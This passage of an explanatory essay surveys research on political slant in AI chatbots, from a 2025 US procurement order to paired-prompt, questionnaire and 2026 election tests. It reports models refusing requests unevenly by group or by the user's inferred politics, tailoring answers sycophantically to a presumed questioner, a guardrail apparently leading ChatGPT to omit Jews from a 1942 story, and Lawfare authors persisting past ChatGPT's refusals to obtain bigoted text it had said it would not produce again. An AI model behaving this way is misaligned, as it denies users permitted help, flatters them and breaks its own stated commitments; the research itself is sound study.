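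The order lets agencies buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be factually accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order defines DEI to include the suppression of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, but it names no right-wing dogma. On a strict reading, the two principles could also conflict, because an accurate answer about research on discrimination may have to use the concepts in that definition.

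The order requires less than its title suggests. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and a company can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing its system instructions, specifications or test results. The ban on intentional encoding fits Chau's account of deliberate design. It would not cover a slant that a model picked up from its training text, as Levin describes, though the broader demand for neutrality might. The order also does not regulate what companies sell to the public, on the ground that the government "should be hesitant" to do so.

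The financial threat is still real. New contracts must include the principles, and a company that breaks them and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) notes that the government is the technology industry's biggest customer. The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025) describes the order in a caption as the first explicit attempt by the American government to shape the ideological behaviour of AI, and warns in its headline that the order encourages companies to censor their chatbots. Chau had attributed the first such attempt to the Biden administration, whose own order on AI he blamed for part of Gemini's slant. A company that once softened its chatbot's answers for fear of another Tay now also has a financial reason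 to soften them, in the opposite political direction.

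## What tests of chatbots' political answers have found

A screenshot records only one of the answers that a chatbot might have given. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put the same prompts to language models repeatedly and found that, for 7.6% of the prompts, a single run did not reflect how the model usually responds. It recommends running each prompt at least ten times. The prompts tested safety rules rather than politics, so the exact rate may not apply to political questions.

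A paired-prompt test gets around this by sending two matched requests many times. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot for a joke about group A 20 times, starting a new conversation each time, and then does the same for group B. The chatbot refuses 14 of the requests about A and 3 of those about B. The gap in refusal rates is

14/20 − 3/20 = 70% − 15% = 55 percentage points.

Forty requests give only a rough estimate, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 points. But if the choice of group made no difference, a gap this wide would appear in only about one such test in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation.

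If the chatbot treats both groups alike and refuses 42.5% of all requests, the overall rate in the example, a user who tries each request once has a 24% chance (0.425 × 0.575) of getting a refusal for A and a joke for B. About one user in four would have a screenshot that looked like proof of bias, and about as many would have one showing the opposite.

The jokes that the chatbot does tell might also be kinder to one group, so slant needs to be scored separately from refusals. A researcher who threw out the refusals and compared only the remaining jokes could miss a large bias.

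*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often models refused harmful requests about different groups. Among religions, every model refused most often for Jews and Muslims, while Christians and atheists were always among the three groups with the lowest rates. The models also refused requests about Mexicans more often than requests about Americans, Canadians or the French. A conservative could fairly complain about the figures for Christians, but the pattern looks more like caution about the groups that people most associate with being targets of hate speech than hostility to Christianity, since atheists got equally little protection.

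### The first tests

In April 2023, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave ChatGPT a series of political statements and told it to reply only "Support" or "Not support", based on whether the facts supported each one. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that they presented each statement and its opposite in separate conversations, and repeated each three times. ChatGPT consistently supported the claims that single-payer healthcare, a ban on semi-automatic weapons and higher taxes on high incomes would benefit society, and rejected the opposite claims.

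On other subjects, ChatGPT rejected both a statement and its opposite. For example, it did not support the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy or the claim that it would be bad. Brookings calls such answers inconsistent, but they make sense if the facts don't settle the question, because ChatGPT was instructed to judge by the facts. On that reading, the left-leaning answers are harder to explain, since facts alone don't settle the right level of taxation either.

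Brookings also asked ChatGPT, in separate questions, whether Joe Biden was a good president and whether Donald Trump had been one. ChatGPT began both answers by saying it was neutral. It then listed some of Biden's "notable accomplishments" but none of Trump's, a difference that a count of refusals would miss.

*More human than human*, by Fabio Motoki and two co-authors, drew much more press attention that year by reporting that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats on the great majority of 62 questions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized its method in AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*. The paper had tested an older model, text-davinci-003, with a prompt that forced it to choose from four levels of agreement. When Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT the same questions without requiring a choice, the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion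 on 52 of the 62 and the free GPT-3.5 version on 33. Requiring a multiple-choice answer made both versions respond directly about 80% of the time.

Another critic, Colin Fraser, found a worse problem with the prompt, which also asked how an average Democrat and an average Republican would answer. When he reversed the order of the two parties, the model agreed with Republicans most of the time. This undermines the paper's main result, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT was neutral, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not claim that it was. They counted an answer as a refusal if it gave only the view of a third party, such as economists, and such an answer can still be slanted.

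David Rozado's questionnaire results are more reliable. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), he gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, varying the wording around the questions. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10 on each axis, the models averaged −3.7 on economics and −4.2 on social issues, both left of centre. Random answers scored near the centre, so the tests themselves did not produce the lean. However, one of the 11, the Nolan Test, rated most of the models as moderates.

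These scores almost entirely exclude refusals. About a third of GPT-4's responses were invalid, mostly because it said it had no political preferences, and Rozado's program then asked again, up to ten times. The scores are a fair measure of which way GPT-4 leaned when pressed, but a user who asked only once would often have got no opinion.

ChatGPT's guardrails also let through material far worse than a joke about women. In *It Was Smart for an AI*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) describe trying to get bigoted text out of ChatGPT. At first it answered a request for a sexist song with a series of empowering anthems. With persistence they obtained offensive material about women, Jews and the Holocaust, including one piece so vile that they declined to print it in full. ChatGPT produced such material even after telling Wittes in an interview that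 it would not do so again.

Gaumond and Wittes also asked ChatGPT to continue a story about a man driving trains in Germany in February 1942. ChatGPT said the trains carried troops, supplies and possibly civilians and, despite heavy hints, never mentioned Jews. Gaumond and Wittes suspected that rules against offensive content had made it avoid the subject. If so, a guardrail meant to protect Jews led ChatGPT to leave them out of a story about the Holocaust. A few conversations cannot show how often this happened, but they do show that ChatGPT was both too strict and too lax.

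### Which stage of training produces the lean

Rozado also tested five base models but calls the evidence inconclusive. Their scores were close to the centre, which might suggest that the lean comes from later training. However, the scores were hard to tell apart from random guessing, 42% of the responses were invalid, and human raters agreed with the automatic reading of the answers only 56% of the time. A base model might also have absorbed a lean from its training text that becomes visible only once further training teaches it to answer questions.

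Rozado did show that fine-tuning can create a political lean. He used about 32,000 passages from conservative magazines, conservative authors and machine-written answers to turn a version of GPT-3.5 into "RightWingGPT", which scored on the right. A similar amount of left-wing material produced a model that scored on the left. This supports Brian Chau's claim that a model's politics are easy to change in either direction. As Rozado says, it is not evidence that any company set out to do so. It also does not test RLHF, because he used example answers rather than human ratings.

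Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found a way to question base models that did not depend on coherent replies. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion polls and read off the probability that each of nine models gave to each answer. They then compared those probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N answers in order, the match is

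alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps along the scale that separate the two sets of answers. If everyone in a group says "a great deal" and the model always picks the next of four options, "a fair amount", W is 1 and the alignment is 0.67. If the model always picks "not at all", the alignment is 0. Averaged over all the questions, four of the models scored as follows.

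| Model | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned with human feedback) | 0.683 | 0.721 |
| AI21 j1-grande (base) | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned with human feedback) | 0.780 | 0.788 |

OpenAI's tuned model matched both groups worse than davinci did, and the drop was much larger for conservatives. This was partly because it usually put over 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its answers expressed approval of Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than even among Democrats. Reinforcement learning can exaggerate raters' preferences in this way.

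OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of human feedback. AI21's tuned model, which Santurkar and colleagues describe as behaving much like the base models, also shifted slightly towards liberals. Human feedback therefore does not always move a model far, and the size of the shift may depend on who gives the feedback and what they are told.

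The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off people, which roughly fits what OpenAI had published about the contractors who rated the models' answers. Hardly any of those contractors were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups that the models matched worst. But the base models also matched older people badly, before any contractor had rated them, which weakens the case that the raters caused the mismatch.

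Later work compares base and tuned versions of the same model, which is a better test. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) did this for Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using questions from a large American election survey. All three base models were near the political centre, while the tuned versions were close to strong Democrats. The base models mostly gave the same answers when the options were reordered, so they were not just guessing. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models near zero and tuned ones further left, although the size of the lean often changed with the questionnaire.

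The training text may still contribute to chatbots' left lean. Another Rozado paper, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), found a very mild left lean in base models with three of its four methods. The fourth, questionnaires, placed them at the centre.

Most of the lean therefore seems to appear, or at least grow much larger, after the base model is finished. None of these comparisons separates the effect of RLHF from that of the fine-tuning that usually comes before it. Researchers would need to compare copies of the same model from just before and just after RLHF to do that.

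### Slant in newer models

In 2025 political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth asked Americans to rate the slant of chatbots' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw four times as much left-wing slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which on average they could not distinguish from neutral. They saw the second-most left-wing slant in models from Elon Musk's xAI.

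Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, concedes that an answer people perceive as slanted is not necessarily wrong. But many of the topics were about values rather than facts. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, which is hard to attribute to expert consensus. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived.

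OpenAI published its own test, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, in October 2025. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic, from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, including refusing a political question without good reason. Such refusals were rare. The more common faults were stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and amplifying the user's anger. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models.

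A score of this kind has no direction, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT leaned left. The closest evidence is OpenAI's finding that angry liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. The five wordings are also often different questions. On immigration, one is about why conservatives oppose people crossing the southern border and another is about the costs of an open border, so different answers are not necessarily a sign of bias.

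A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported a stricter test using 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. The test scored even-handedness, or whether both requests got equally good help, separately from refusals.

| Model | Even-handed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not given in the text |
| Grok 4 | 96% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
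| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not given in the text |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 9% |

Anthropic was grading its own product with its own model, though GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched that model's 92% of the time. Some of the disagreements were over hedged answers that, for the user, amounted to refusals. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

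The Washington Post got very different results in June 2026, when it put political questions to six models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers, and Grok 4.3 did so in 40%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-leaning answers more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as a conservative chatbot, leaned left. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

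Both tests can be right, even allowing for the newer models, because Anthropic asked chatbots for help with a stated position, while the Post asked them what the position should be. A chatbot can write equally good essays for and against gun control on request and still give only one side when someone asks whether guns should be banned.

Giving both sides is not always better. When asked whether the United States should conquer new territory by force, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying it could help the economy. Grok's one-sidedly right-wing answer on transgender rights matched Musk's public position, and The Decoder suspects a deliberate intervention. That is plausible because the rest of Grok's answers leaned left, but the match alone does not prove it.

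The political middle also differs by country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish political issues. Five of the six usually stayed near the middle of Swedish politics, where support for public healthcare is not a particularly left-wing position. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

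### When the chatbot knows who is asking

Most of these tests use an anonymous questioner, but a chatbot may still produce answers suited to the sort of person who usually asks. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models tended to infer that the questioner wanted a Democratic answer. When the prompt described the questioner as a conservative Republican, all six models moved to the right, and the models furthest left moved most. Describing the questioner as a progressive changed very little. Conservatives who don't mention their politics therefore get the left-leaning answer. Some of the measured lean may come from models trying to please a questioner presumed to be liberal. Models that already lean left also have less room to move further left, which could partly explain why the progressive description had so little effect.

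*Framing the Narrative* (2026) added short biographies of the user to political questions and found that some models refused the same question more often when the biography suggested the user was conservative. Llama 4 Scout refused conservative users 13.5% of the time and the comparison group 3.1%. This is one of the clearest measurements of the unequal treatment that critics alleged in 2022, though it compares users rather than topics. Most of the models that refused often were small. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of these questions overall.

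A high refusal rate alone is a poor measure of fairness. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a paired test on international conflicts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B each refused a little over a fifth of requests outright. GPT-OSS-120B refused only one side of a pair in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18% for Qwen. When the OpenAI model refused, it usually refused both sides. Qwen was much less consistent, but that would be bias only if its refusals mainly affected the same countries.

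The most lopsided result so far came from a test on the 2026 midterm elections. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it was not simply predicting the winner. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

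Days before the election, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. The project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The forced-choice test, much like the 2023 questionnaire, had removed the refusals and hedges that ordinary users nearly always get. A preference that appears only when ChatGPT is forced to choose could still affect what its ordinary answers emphasise, but it is little guide to how often ChatGPT tells people how to vote.

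With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They changed in what they emphasised, but not substantially in tone or sources. The shift is small and the figures are preliminary, but a Democrat and a Republican who compare screenshots may be seeing the effects of their own past conversations.
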